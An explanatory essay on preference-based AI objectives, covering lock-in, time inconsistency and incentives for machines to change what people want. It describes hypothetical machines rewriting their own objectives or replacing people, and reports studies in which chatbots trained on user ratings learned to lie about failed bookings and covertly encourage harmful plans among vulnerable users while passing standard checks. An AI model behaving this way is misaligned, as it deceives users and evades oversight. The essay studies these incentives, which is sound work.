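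The essayist niplav (2023) describes a less violent version. Suppose genes partly determine how strongly people want to have been born, and we could select for those genes. If the preferences of possible people count, we should produce as many such people as possible, as fast as possible. niplav guesses that they wouldn't be much happier than people are now, since wanting very much to exist is different from enjoying life.

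The machine could also raise U by persuading people to be content with the world as it is. Hal Finney, a computer scientist who commented on the post, thought this would not be a disaster, because there are probably limits to how far anyone can persuade people, and learning to enjoy life as you find it is old advice. Wei Dai answered that a machine that reached those limits would alter people physically instead. He also imagined a machine that isn't clever enough to persuade anybody, so it builds a cleverer one to advise it. The second machine modifies the first to be perfectly satisfied with things as they are, and both shut down without changing anything for humanity.

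### Everyone alive now

U′ removes the incentive to replace people. The twenty successors don't exist when the machine decides, so their preferences don't count. Leaving the two existing people alone scores 12 and replacing them scores −40, so the machine leaves them alone. It also has no reason to talk them into being content, as long as it judges the result by the preferences they had beforehand.

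But U′ changes whenever someone is born or dies. Suppose a machine manages public works in a very small town and can complete only one of two projects. P restores an old theatre and Q builds a sea wall. A and B live there now. Halfway through the work A will die and C will be born, whatever the machine does.

| | P (theatre) | Q (sea wall) | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | Now |
| B | 1 | 2 | Now and later |
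| C | 0 | 6 | Later |

Today the theatre wins by 6 to 2, so the machine starts restoring it. Once A has died and C has been born, the sea wall wins by 8 to 1, and the machine abandons a half-restored theatre. The machine's choices are inconsistent over time, even though nobody in the town is present-biased or has changed their preferences.

A machine that can predict its own behaviour and rewrite its own code would foresee this switch. By today's count, the sea wall that results from switching is worth 2, while the theatre that results from preventing the switch is worth 6. The machine therefore gains 4 by replacing U′ with U″ and setting T₀ to today. Its plans are consistent from then on, and it will finish the theatre for A after A has died, even though B and C object.

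This is lock-in, and it fixes the machine's objective to one generation's preferences. Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, but she was restraining herself, whereas the machine restrains itself for A's benefit at the expense of B and C. The date of lock-in is also arbitrary. If the machine had first gained the ability to rewrite itself after A's death, it would have locked in the preferences of B and C and built the wall. If C had been born before A died, all three would have counted and the wall would have won by 8 to 6. Wei Dai, who isn't a utilitarian himself, doubts that any utilitarian would want this kind of utilitarianism.

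### Accepting the lock-in

Some readers thought U″ was the right outcome. The commenter wedrifid pointed out that many living people care about future people, so a machine serving the living would look after future people too. Another, Kutta, argued that anything worth considering is already part of what people now care about. On this view, adding the preferences of future people would be as arbitrary as adding those of a machine that wants to make paperclips.

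To include this kind of concern in the example, suppose A and B each add to their own rating of a project some fraction k of C's rating. The theatre still scores 6, because C rates it zero, while the sea wall scores 2 + 12k. The wall wins if k is more than a third. So a locked-in machine could treat later generations well if the locked-in generation were moderately unselfish.

Whether later people's preferences count then depends on what the living care about. People can care about their descendants without caring that they get what they want, and many grandparents would rather their grandchildren kept the family's religion than chose freely. A machine that had fixed its objective in 1750 would still give weight to the view, common then among both women and men, that wives should obey their husbands. One commenter replied that this is less likely if the machine works from what people would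 want if they were wiser. That may be true, but C would still have a say only because A and B, or wiser versions of them, wanted her to have one.

The exclusions that preferentists make for other reasons can also remove C's protection. A builder might ignore wishes about other people's lives, either to avoid double counting or because such wishes have little to do with the wisher's own good, and this sets k to zero. Anyone who relies on the altruism of the living to make U″ acceptable has to count their wishes about other people's lives.

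niplav adds that an objective limited to existing preferences puts pressure on the living as well. Someone with a stable preference usually has a reason to want to keep it, because she is more likely to get what she wants if she goes on wanting it. A machine that served her would then help to stabilise her values, although most of us would like people to be able to grow morally. niplav doesn't expect this to matter much in practice, since human preferences are probably never fully consistent.

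One advantage of a fixed date is that nobody can gain influence by adding to the population. Under U′, a group that doubled its numbers would double its weight at the machine's next decision. niplav gives the extreme example of a preference for as many copies of itself to exist as possible. If each new copy counted, a machine could fill the universe with them. With a fixed date, the preference counts only for those who held it on that date.

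### Whether the inconsistency is a programming error

Mitchell Porter, another commenter, denied that a well-designed machine would rewrite itself. He argued that the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function changes over time. U′ and U″ score the same future differently, so a machine that really had U′ would lose something by adopting U″.

Whether Wei Dai is right depends on how one reads U′. On his reading, the machine judges the whole future by the preferences of whoever is alive when it decides, and rewriting itself gains 4. On the other reading, the machine judges each period by the preferences of the people alive in that period and adds up the results. Suppose the town can switch projects halfway through and the ratings in the table apply to each half separately. The theatre followed by the sea wall scores 6 + 8 = 14, while the theatre throughout scores 6 + 1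 = 7. A machine with this objective plans the switch from the start and has no reason to prevent it.

So the inconsistency is avoidable, but the second reading brings back the original problem in a worse form. If the machine kills the two living people early on, they no longer count in later periods, and their twenty successors contribute 100 in each one. Under U, the people killed at least continued to count. Porter's objection shows that a consistent machine needs a single fixed way of scoring histories, but not how that score should treat people whom the machine itself brings into existence.

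Stuart Armstrong suggested what he called a simple hack. The machine would judge each decision only by people's current preferences, ignoring how the decision might change those preferences, and would incur a large penalty for deaths. For example, it would decide whether to industrialise a traditional society based on what its members want now, then follow their new preferences afterwards. In the discussion of *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Justin Shovelain asked what would stop such a machine from immediately rewriting itself to follow the current preferences for ever. Another reader noted that a person frozen in the hope of later revival might not count as dead, yet would have no current preferences for the machine to consider.

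Armstrong accepted that the idea didn't work as he had hoped. He said an earlier version had worked reasonably well for a machine that answers one question and then stops. That makes sense, because such a machine makes no later decisions that could conflict with its first.

### The wish to be left alone

Kutta also thought the forum question had an easy answer. If people prefer not to have their preferences adjusted to suit the universe, then adjusting them leaves that preference unsatisfied, so a machine that satisfies preferences won't do it unless they want to be changed.

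In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Zinke replies that the machine could first change the wish to be left alone. Suppose Ann wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. If the machine removes the second wish and then the first, it never acts against a wish that Ann still has. If a third wish protects the second, the machine should start with the third, and if the series of protecting wishes never ends, it should change all the wishes at once.

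This reply is ingenious, but it doesn't fit most people who object to brainwashing. Instead of a series of separate wishes, they have one general wish that nobody tamper with any of their preferences, including this one. Zinke admits that nobody could remove such a wish without violating it, but points out that enough new satisfaction could still outweigh the violation. That depends on the objective. U′ doesn't count the new satisfaction if the machine judges by the preferences people have at the time of decision. If an objective also counts the preferences people will have afterwards, violating a strong wish to be left alone can count as a one-off loss. Under the right objective, the general wish therefore protects people who are alive, but it doesn't protect the unborn, who have no preferences yet to tamper with.

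Zinke thinks it is sometimes acceptable to change people's preferences. If Ann has a terrible voice that lessons can't improve, a good parent might encourage her interest in painting. If Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains and Ben wants the sea, and they can't afford both, a friend might try to get one of them to prefer the other's choice. But Zinke also imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, Ann will come out of the machine with a very strong preference that it did. If maximum satisfaction is all that matters, everyone ought to be plugged into the machine.

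Zinke considers a rule that would prevent this: satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. The obvious reasons for the rule are that people have a right to run their own lives and that they should form their own preferences, and neither concerns how much satisfaction there is. The same doubt applies to U′. Giving priority to people who already exist is a sensible restriction, but it doesn't follow from the idea that satisfied preferences are good.

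### The dead and the merely possible

A reader called Nanani asked why a machine should consider the dead and the unborn at all. Nanani argued that we can only guess what they would want, so the machine should give more weight to the living, whose preferences it can discover. This is a reason to be cautious about guesses, but we can sometimes know what the dead and the unborn would want too. A may have left precise written instructions about the theatre, and we can know that C would rather not drown without meeting her.

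Hare's rule from the previous section, which ignores what people want now for a later time, would exclude A's wishes about the town after her death, and so would Overvold's test. This is plausible as an account of what is good for A, but most people want others to respect their wills and keep promises made to them. A machine that ignored A's wishes once she died would disappoint B, who will also die one day. Under U′, B's concern gives the dead some indirect protection, much as the concern of the living protects the unborn under U″. Counting the dead directly would give them far more power. If a hundred dead townspeople had loved the theatre as much as A did, the theatre would beat the sea wall by 501 to 8, and B and C could not change the result.

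The economist Robin Hanson recommended including everybody. His approach, dealism, treats a moral view as a deal whose scope we have to choose. The scope can range from a dictator imposing personal preferences on everyone else to a deal that covers all creatures that have ever existed or ever could. Hanson warned that choosing anything narrower than the full scope may be a slippery slope. Those who ignore possible creatures may go on to ignore future ones, then animals, then people who don't share their values, until they count only the builders of the machine and their friends.

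Wei Dai asked how much weight each possible creature should get. A commenter, RobinZ, explained that equal weights don't work because every possible set of preferences has an exact opposite. For each possible person who rates the sea wall 6 above the theatre, there is another who rates the theatre 6 above the sea wall, so the sum is zero whatever the machine does. Hanson replied that this made his view impotent rather than wrong, and that the preferences of existing creatures could break the tie. One would create the creatures that existing creatures want to exist, and then satisfy them.

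That tie-break returns the decision to the living. When Wei Dai asked why animals would get any weight in a deal, Hanson answered that creatures get weight because they have something to offer, or because others who have something to offer care about them. Critics in the discussion compared this to the view that might makes right. A will be dead before C can do anything for her, so C has nothing to offer A. C's weight would therefore depend on whether the living cared about C, as it does under U″. Weighting possible people by how likely they are to exist doesn't help either, because the machine can change that likelihood. It would have the same reason as before to bring about the twenty successors.

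### People who will exist anyway

It seems the machine could solve both examples by counting everyone who will exist whatever it does and ignoring people who will exist only if it chooses to create them. The twenty successors then count for nothing, so the two living people are safe. C counts in full, because she will be born in any case. The sea wall wins by 8 to 6 both today and later, and the machine has no reason to rewrite itself.

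But very few future people are like C. Parfit pointed out that who is born depends on exactly when the parents conceive, so any large policy soon changes which people exist. Restoring a theatre would bring different workers to the town than building a sea wall would, and some of them would marry people they would otherwise never have met. After a few generations, there might be nobody alive who would have been born under both plans. The people who will exist whichever plan is chosen would then be few besides those alive today, the population that U″ locks in. As new people were born, they would join the list, and the machine's plans would start to change again.

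Christian Szegedy, another commenter, proposed that the machine should never be responsible for creating new people and should leave that to those who already exist. This is a good rule against deliberate replacement, but a machine that managed housing or medicine would still influence how many people were born, and which ones, without deciding to create anyone.

### Antifrustrationism

The philosopher Christoph Fehige changes what counts as good rather than whose preferences count. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is no better or worse than not having the preference at all, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad, but, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes him, "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences".

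Several earlier cases support him. Zinke's machine seems unlikely to benefit Ann by giving her a passion for the day the last dinosaur died. In Parfit's example of the addictive drug, enough satisfied cravings outweighed the wish not to be an addict. If satisfying a newly created desire adds nothing, no number of injections can make up for that frustrated wish.

Antifrustrationism also removes the incentive to replace people. Suppose the good future satisfies the two living people completely. Replacement takes each of them from 6 to −20, a loss of 26, so it creates 52 units of frustration. The successors are satisfied, so they add nothing, however many there are.

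The machine therefore no longer has to ignore future people in order to keep the living safe. It can count everyone who ever exists, as U does, but add up only their frustration. In the town, the theatre leaves B short by 1 and C by 6, a total of 7, while the sea wall leaves A short by 5. The wall is better on any date, so the machine's plans don't change as people are born and die. It also doesn't matter if each project leads to the birth of a different C, since the machine only has to compare how much frustration each C would suffer. The doctrine doesn't help a machine that counts only the living. Today the theatre would frustrate them by 1 and the wall by 5, but later the theatre would frustrate them by 7 and the wall by 0, so the machine would still switch from the theatre to the wall.

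The drawback is that new lives can make the world worse but never better. Someone with a thousand satisfied wishes and one frustrated wish adds a little frustration to the world, and the satisfied wishes do not offset it. An empty world is as good as a perfect one and better than any world people are likely to live in. Suppose the two living people would have a thousand descendants, each with just 1 unit of frustration in an otherwise excellent life. Killing the two people causes 52 units of frustration and prevents 1,000. A machine that minimised total frustration would kill them or, if it could, secretly make them infertile.

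Fehige presents antifrustrationism as a view about how good worlds are, and someone can hold it and still believe that killing people is wrong. But a builder would have to add that prohibition separately and, as with Zinke's rule, justify it by something other than the amount of frustration.

A compromise would give newly created satisfaction a small positive weight, but enough successors could still outweigh the loss to the people they replace. At a tenth of its full weight, a life with 100 units of satisfaction and 1 of frustration counts as good again, since 10 is more than 1, and the machine no longer has a reason to prevent it. However, each easily pleased successor contributes 0.5, so 105 of them outweigh the 52 units that the two living people would lose. A smaller weight would raise the number of successors required, but only a weight of zero would keep replacement from increasing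 the total however many there were.

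## Preventing the learner from changing what people want

Wei Dai's machine could raise its score by making people easier to please instead of replacing them, and so could a much less powerful machine. A video platform, for example, responds to what people like now and also affects what they come to like, whether or not anyone at the company intends it.

A machine has an influence incentive when every way of maximising its objective alters what people want. Whether it has one depends largely on which preferences the objective counts, such as those a person has now or those she will have later. The Russian's wife also had to choose between her husband's earlier and later preferences, but she had no control over what he would come to want.

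### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues model this problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a machine chooses an action at each step, the action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the dynamic version, an action can also change the person's "cognitive state". Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the machine can change the standard by which the person judges it.

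In the model, the machine starts with complete information about how every version of the person would rate every action and how each action would change the person. It does not have to infer preferences from behaviour, so any remaining problem must come from the objective.

A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning from feedback can't reliably separate them. Unless the builder represents beliefs separately, the model treats correcting Ron's mistake about his drugs the same way as changing his values.

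At each step of the main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob rate the machine's actions as follows.

| | Machine pushes conspiracies | Machine does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's changed values | 100 | −100 |

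Suppose the machine adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. The first push scores −100, because he still has his original values, and each later push scores 100. Doing nothing scores 10 per step. Over two steps, pushing totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so the machine leaves him alone. Over three steps, pushing totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30, so it pushes. Over n steps, pushing beats doing nothing by 90n − 200, which is positive from the third step and keeps growing.

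One could defend the machine on the grounds that Bob ends up content and three steps of his life go better by his own ratings. But this assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which is as hard to establish here as it was for the Russian at 25 and at 60. One could also argue that if Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have rated the first push far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own ratings to match, and each version would keep giving more extreme ratings to outweigh the other's, without end.

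They also describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. The tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same numbers, yet many people who would condemn the machine there would hesitate to condemn the trainer. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. A builder could add more detail to the model, for example that the conspiracy theories are false, but would first have to decide which details matter.

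### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person rates each step. The table shows what each objective would lead the machine to do to Bob over three or more steps if he starts with his original values.

| Objective | What the machine maximises | Bob's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the ratings he gives at each step | Pushes | Invites influence |
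| Final reward | The sum of his ratings of all the steps, using his values at the end | Pushes | Invites influence even more strongly |
| Initial reward | The same sum, using his values at the start | Does nothing | Locks values in, and can still invite influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The same sum, using the values he would have had at each step if the machine had done nothing | Does nothing | Can still invite influence |
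| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only among plans that leave his values to develop as they would have without the machine | Does nothing | Often makes the machine do nothing |
| Myopic reward | His present rating of the next step alone | Does nothing | Invites influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | The sum of ratings by one set of values that the builder considers correct | Depends on the values chosen | Relies on the builder's judgement, and can still invite influence |
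| ParetoUD | No single sum: a plan qualifies if every version of him rates it at least as highly as doing nothing | Does nothing | Often makes the machine do nothing |

One argument for final reward is that people often understand a decision better in hindsight. But the machine can influence the values they will have when they look back. Even with only one step to plan, pushing scores 100 by the values Bob has afterwards, while doing nothing scores 10.

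Initial reward protects Bob only if the machine learns his values early enough. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the plan that earns the most reward is to keep pushing him toward conspiracy theories, and to push him back if he recovers. Relearning his values every year might not help, since a machine that had kept him a conspiracy theorist would find that he still wanted conspiracy theories.

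ParetoUD is short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability". The machine can consider only plans that no version of the person would think worse than doing nothing. Among these, it must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This allows some influence, provided that every version of the person welcomes the result. The original Bob objects to every push, so doing nothing is the only plan left in his case. The same happens to Diana, who may never get off the couch. ParetoUD is the safest of the eight objectives, but the value of its guarantee depends on whether doing nothing is an acceptable outcome.

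### Holding to the original values

Under initial reward, a machine is always judged by today's values, so changing what people want does not change how outcomes are scored. This might appeal to a builder worried about manipulation, but the machine could still gain by changing someone's values, because the outcome that ranks highest by her present values may be one in which she has different values.

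Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit to show this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate the life, and they have him rate each step of it at −10. If each step is a month, and the ambitious Derek rates a month of poetry at 10 and a month without it at 0, then by his initial values a year of poetry scores 120 and a year without it scores 0. An assistant using those values therefore encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. By the ratings he gives at the time, which are 10 for the first month and −10 for each of the other eleven, the same year scores −100.

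Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. So does myopic reward, since the first month looks good to him. Under final reward, however, the best plan is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, presumably so that he looks back on his poetry with his old ambition restored.

It isn't obvious that the assistant wrongs Derek. He wanted to be a poet whether or not he would enjoy it, much as the young Russian wanted the peasants to have the land whatever he later thought. If Derek had asked for this help knowing how he would come to feel, his later misery would be partly his own choice. But initial reward gives the assistant no reason to find out whether he knew. The assistant would encourage him in the same way even if he had never imagined hating the life he wanted.

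In another example, the person's original goal gives the assistant a reason to change that goal. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original values, the outcome improves from −1 to a perfect 0, but by his new, anxious values it scores −5. Even ParetoUD allows this, apparently because every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one. The result is hard to assess because he does drink more water, but a friend would probably have helped him do that without making him anxious.

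A machine that maximises initial reward may also prevent harmless changes. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking game in which a person and a robot fill pots with onions and deliver the finished soup on plates. The person gradually comes to enjoy whichever job they do. If they start out caring only about plates, handling a single onion moves their preference halfway towards onions. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore has a reason to keep them away from the onions, in case they come to like that job. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to steer them towards onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who enjoys onions has more to enjoy. It can do this by blocking the plates until the person starts handling onions and learns to like it.

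### Short and long planning horizons

Bob would be safe from a machine that planned only two steps ahead. This suggests limiting how far ahead machines plan, so that they can't make people worse off now in order to please them later. A shorter planning horizon rules out any influence that takes more steps to complete than the machine plans for. It can also leave too little time to make up the initial loss, as in Bob's case, so that influence isn't worthwhile.

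A longer horizon weakens this protection. Suppose a machine can permanently change a person's values, and the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run than the machine could ever get from the unchanged one. Carroll and colleagues prove that a machine that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always make the change. The continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time initial loss, however large.

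But some ways of influencing users increase a recommender's reward immediately. Clickbait gets more clicks today but leaves people disillusioned with the platform, so they enjoy everything on it less afterwards. A recommender that plans one step ahead will show clickbait to a trusting user, while one that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

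There isn't always a single threshold between safe and unsafe horizons, either. In one constructed example, influencing the person is impossible with a horizon of one step, unprofitable with two to five, best with six to fifteen, and unprofitable again from sixteen. A real platform has many ways to influence people, each profitable over its own range of horizons, so a horizon that removes the incentive for clickbait may create one for encouraging addiction.

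### Simulated recommender systems

An earlier study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), tested how short-term and long-term recommenders affect simulated users. It represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Users chose from lists of items roughly as the Boltzmann model predicts, and their tastes gradually moved towards the kind of content they had come to expect. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

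One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The researchers then trained a second version of each with a penalty for changing users' tastes. These versions also had to choose items that users would have enjoyed with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated runs.

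| Recommender | By users' tastes at the time | By their original tastes | By tastes formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement would choose the long-term recommender without the penalty, which scored highest on engagement. That recommender also moved users furthest from their original tastes, and its choices had slightly negative value when judged by those tastes. The short-term recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

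The penalty worked, but it cut the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. The penalised versions did better in the last two columns, as expected, since training rewarded them for those scores. More usefully, a program could predict changes in taste from records of past choices, without seeing the tastes themselves. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised long-term recommender on these predictions alone, it scored a total of 15.52 across the three measures, close to the 16.05 it had scored when trained on the simulated users directly. However, the predictions overestimated the unpenalised version's total, putting it at 7.17 when it was actually 3.36.

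The simulation shows that these incentives can produce large changes, but not how large the changes would be on a real platform, because its designers deliberately chose a setting that rewards changing people's tastes. The method also has to assume how tastes lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that records of behaviour can't confirm that assumption.

### Language models trained on user feedback

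Many chatbots let users rate answers, and companies have a reason to train on those ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected ratings of the new version and repeated the process.

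The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky behaviour and political questions. In each setting, the simulated users sometimes rewarded bad answers. For example, they couldn't see whether a booking had failed, and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to encourage harmful plans when people wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme opinions. Another family of models, Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour, including in a version with 27 billion parameters.

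Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for supporting a harmful habit, so the researchers ran a version of the conversations about personal problems in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them and to encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour would be easy to miss. A reviewer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

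Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Banning known forms of manipulation may therefore lead a system to learn one that its builder hasn't thought of.

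These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon gave no protection. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. They expect better training methods to change this.

The study used only simulated users, which were designed to reward bad answers. It also measured ratings and behaviour, which can change without changing what people want for its own sake. The study is good evidence that training on ratings will find weaknesses in how people rate, even rare ones, but much weaker evidence that chatbots change people's deeper values.

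### An experiment with people

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of manipulative AI on 233 people. Each participant considered three imaginary decisions, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

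All the agents used GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, and had information about the participant's personality. The researchers instructed one agent to help. They gave a second agent a hidden goal of steering the participant towards a particular harmful option, and gave a third the same goal with a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants moved towards a harmful option or switched to the good one.

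| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% with the neutral agent), but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made almost no difference, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to get these results. Most participants also found the manipulative agents helpful, including 86.8% of those who discussed purchases with the second agent.

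This tests human susceptibility more directly than the simulations do, but it doesn't show whether incentives would lead agents to manipulate people, because the researchers told them to. The decisions were also hypothetical, and nobody checked whether the new ratings lasted. Many of the changes probably weren't preference changes in the strict sense, since someone misled about a fitness tracker still wants a good one.

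Some evidence about the lasting effects of real platforms comes from a randomised study, cited in *Constructive Alignment*, in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US elections. They consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This suggests that the platform had been affecting their attitudes, but doesn't show that its algorithm did so in order to increase engagement. Their friends' posts might have had a similar effect whatever order the platform showed them in.

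### Which changes are legitimate

A ban on all influence over what people want would exclude useful machines as well as manipulative ones. A good teacher changes what pupils enjoy reading, and people go to therapists partly because they want to care less about some things. Designers therefore need a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

Judging a change in preferences by its results is difficult because it requires a view about which values are better. Someone would have to make such judgements about religion and politics, which is harder than saying that Diana's energetic self is better than her tired self. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change doesn't solve the problem, since Bob would endorse having become a conspiracy theorist.

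The researcher Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. On her account, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about rather than on which values result, and a change is suspect if it undermines the person's ability to determine her own values. Sabour and colleagues similarly distinguish persuasion, which is open and relies on arguments, from manipulation, which is covert and exploits biases or emotional weaknesses. By either standard, a tutor does nothing wrong by lending a pupil novels and discussing them with her, but a system does wrong if it isolates a lonely user from friends who might disagree with it, even if he ends up with admirable values.

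This approach explains most people's reactions to Bob and Diana better than the numbers do. If the trainer reminds Diana of her own plans and stops when she tells it to, she keeps control over what happens to her. Bob would have much less control if the machine chose what to show him by predicting what would convert him.

The test is hard to apply to influence that involves neither arguments nor deception. People often come to like a kind of music because they keep hearing it. A platform that plays a song more often hasn't lied to anyone, but the listeners haven't considered any reasons to like it either. Much of what we value comes from exposure like this, starting in childhood, so most upbringings would fail a strict test, but a platform could pass a lenient one while changing the tastes of a whole country, as long as it never said anything false.

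A test of process doesn't require anyone to predict how a person's values would have developed without the machine. But it assumes a normal level of control over one's own values, and people differ in this. The 2% of users whom the chatbot exploited may have had less control than others before they used it.

### Capping the change

Since it is hard to say which influences are legitimate, a builder could instead limit their total size. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose such a limit, which they call bounded influence. They compare the preferences that someone would be expected to have at each moment when using the system with those she would be expected to have under some baseline. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time t, the system must satisfy two conditions:

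Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every t

The first condition sets a budget, B, for influence over the whole period. The second is meant to limit how fast preferences shift. The proposal allows different measures of the distance, depending on how the builder represents preferences.

Suppose a news app measures Ana's interest in politics each week on a scale of 0 to 100, with a budget of 30 and a weekly limit of 5. The app could use up the budget by moving her 5 points in the first week and keeping her there for six weeks, or by moving her 1 point and keeping her there for thirty weeks.

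The example shows two problems with the formula. The second condition limits how far Ana is from the baseline, not how quickly she gets there, so the app could make the whole 5-point change at once. To limit speed, a builder would have to cap how much the distance grows from one week to the next. The first condition counts a lasting change again every week, so any permanent change exceeds the budget if the period is long enough. That may be right for a news app, but it would prevent a tutor from giving a child a lifelong love of books.

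Using expected preferences also misses some changes. An app that was equally likely to move Ana 20 points up or down would leave her expected interest the same, so the distance would be zero. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by defining influence as any difference in the probabilities of the person's possible paths, but their definition doesn't measure the size of that difference. A builder could combine the two ideas by measuring the average size of the shift in either direction.

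Bounded influence is one of five constraints in the proposal. Another prohibits a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, which would rule out lying about fitness trackers however small the effect. A third requires that people not reject what happened when they judge it by the preferences they have at the end. On its own, this third constraint would have the same weakness as final reward, because a system could change people's preferences so that they approve. A cap on influence limits how much the system can do this.

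Even a well-designed cap treats good and bad changes alike. It can limit the damage a harmful system does, which is valuable for software that serves millions of people. But a small change can matter more than a large one. A large change in someone's taste in music may do no harm, while a slight push could be enough to make a recovering gambler place a bet.

### The choice of baseline

The effect of any cap on influence depends on the baseline the builder chooses. For example, suppose a pupil rates her enjoyment of reading at 40 out of 100. Her rating would fall to 30 without a tutor, rise to 60 with a good human tutor, and rise to 62 with an AI tutor. If the cap is 10 points, the AI tutor stays within it when the baseline is her rating with the human tutor, but exceeds it when the baseline is her current rating or her rating without a tutor.

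| Baseline | Her enjoyment under the baseline | Difference with the AI tutor | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences today | 40 | 22 | No |
| No tutor | 30 | 32 | No |
| A good human tutor | 60 | 2 | Yes |

If today's preferences are the baseline, every later change counts as influence, including changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues included this baseline in their 2022 simulations but called it "very crude", because people's tastes routinely change. Their other baseline was meant to approximate how tastes would develop if people could examine all the available content and choose freely. Nobody has data on people like that, so they substituted random recommendations. These remove the recommender's choices but not the influence of whoever made the content. If most videos on a platform are angry, a random selection will be mostly angry too.

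The dynamic-reward model uses a machine that does nothing as its baseline. This is clear enough for a chatbot that someone could choose not to open, but a platform has to show its users something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treated showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranked posts by votes would show it by default. They admitted that this choice was somewhat arbitrary. Doing nothing can also leave people under someone else's influence. If Ana would otherwise spend the evening on a more addictive app, an app only slightly less addictive will look like an improvement.

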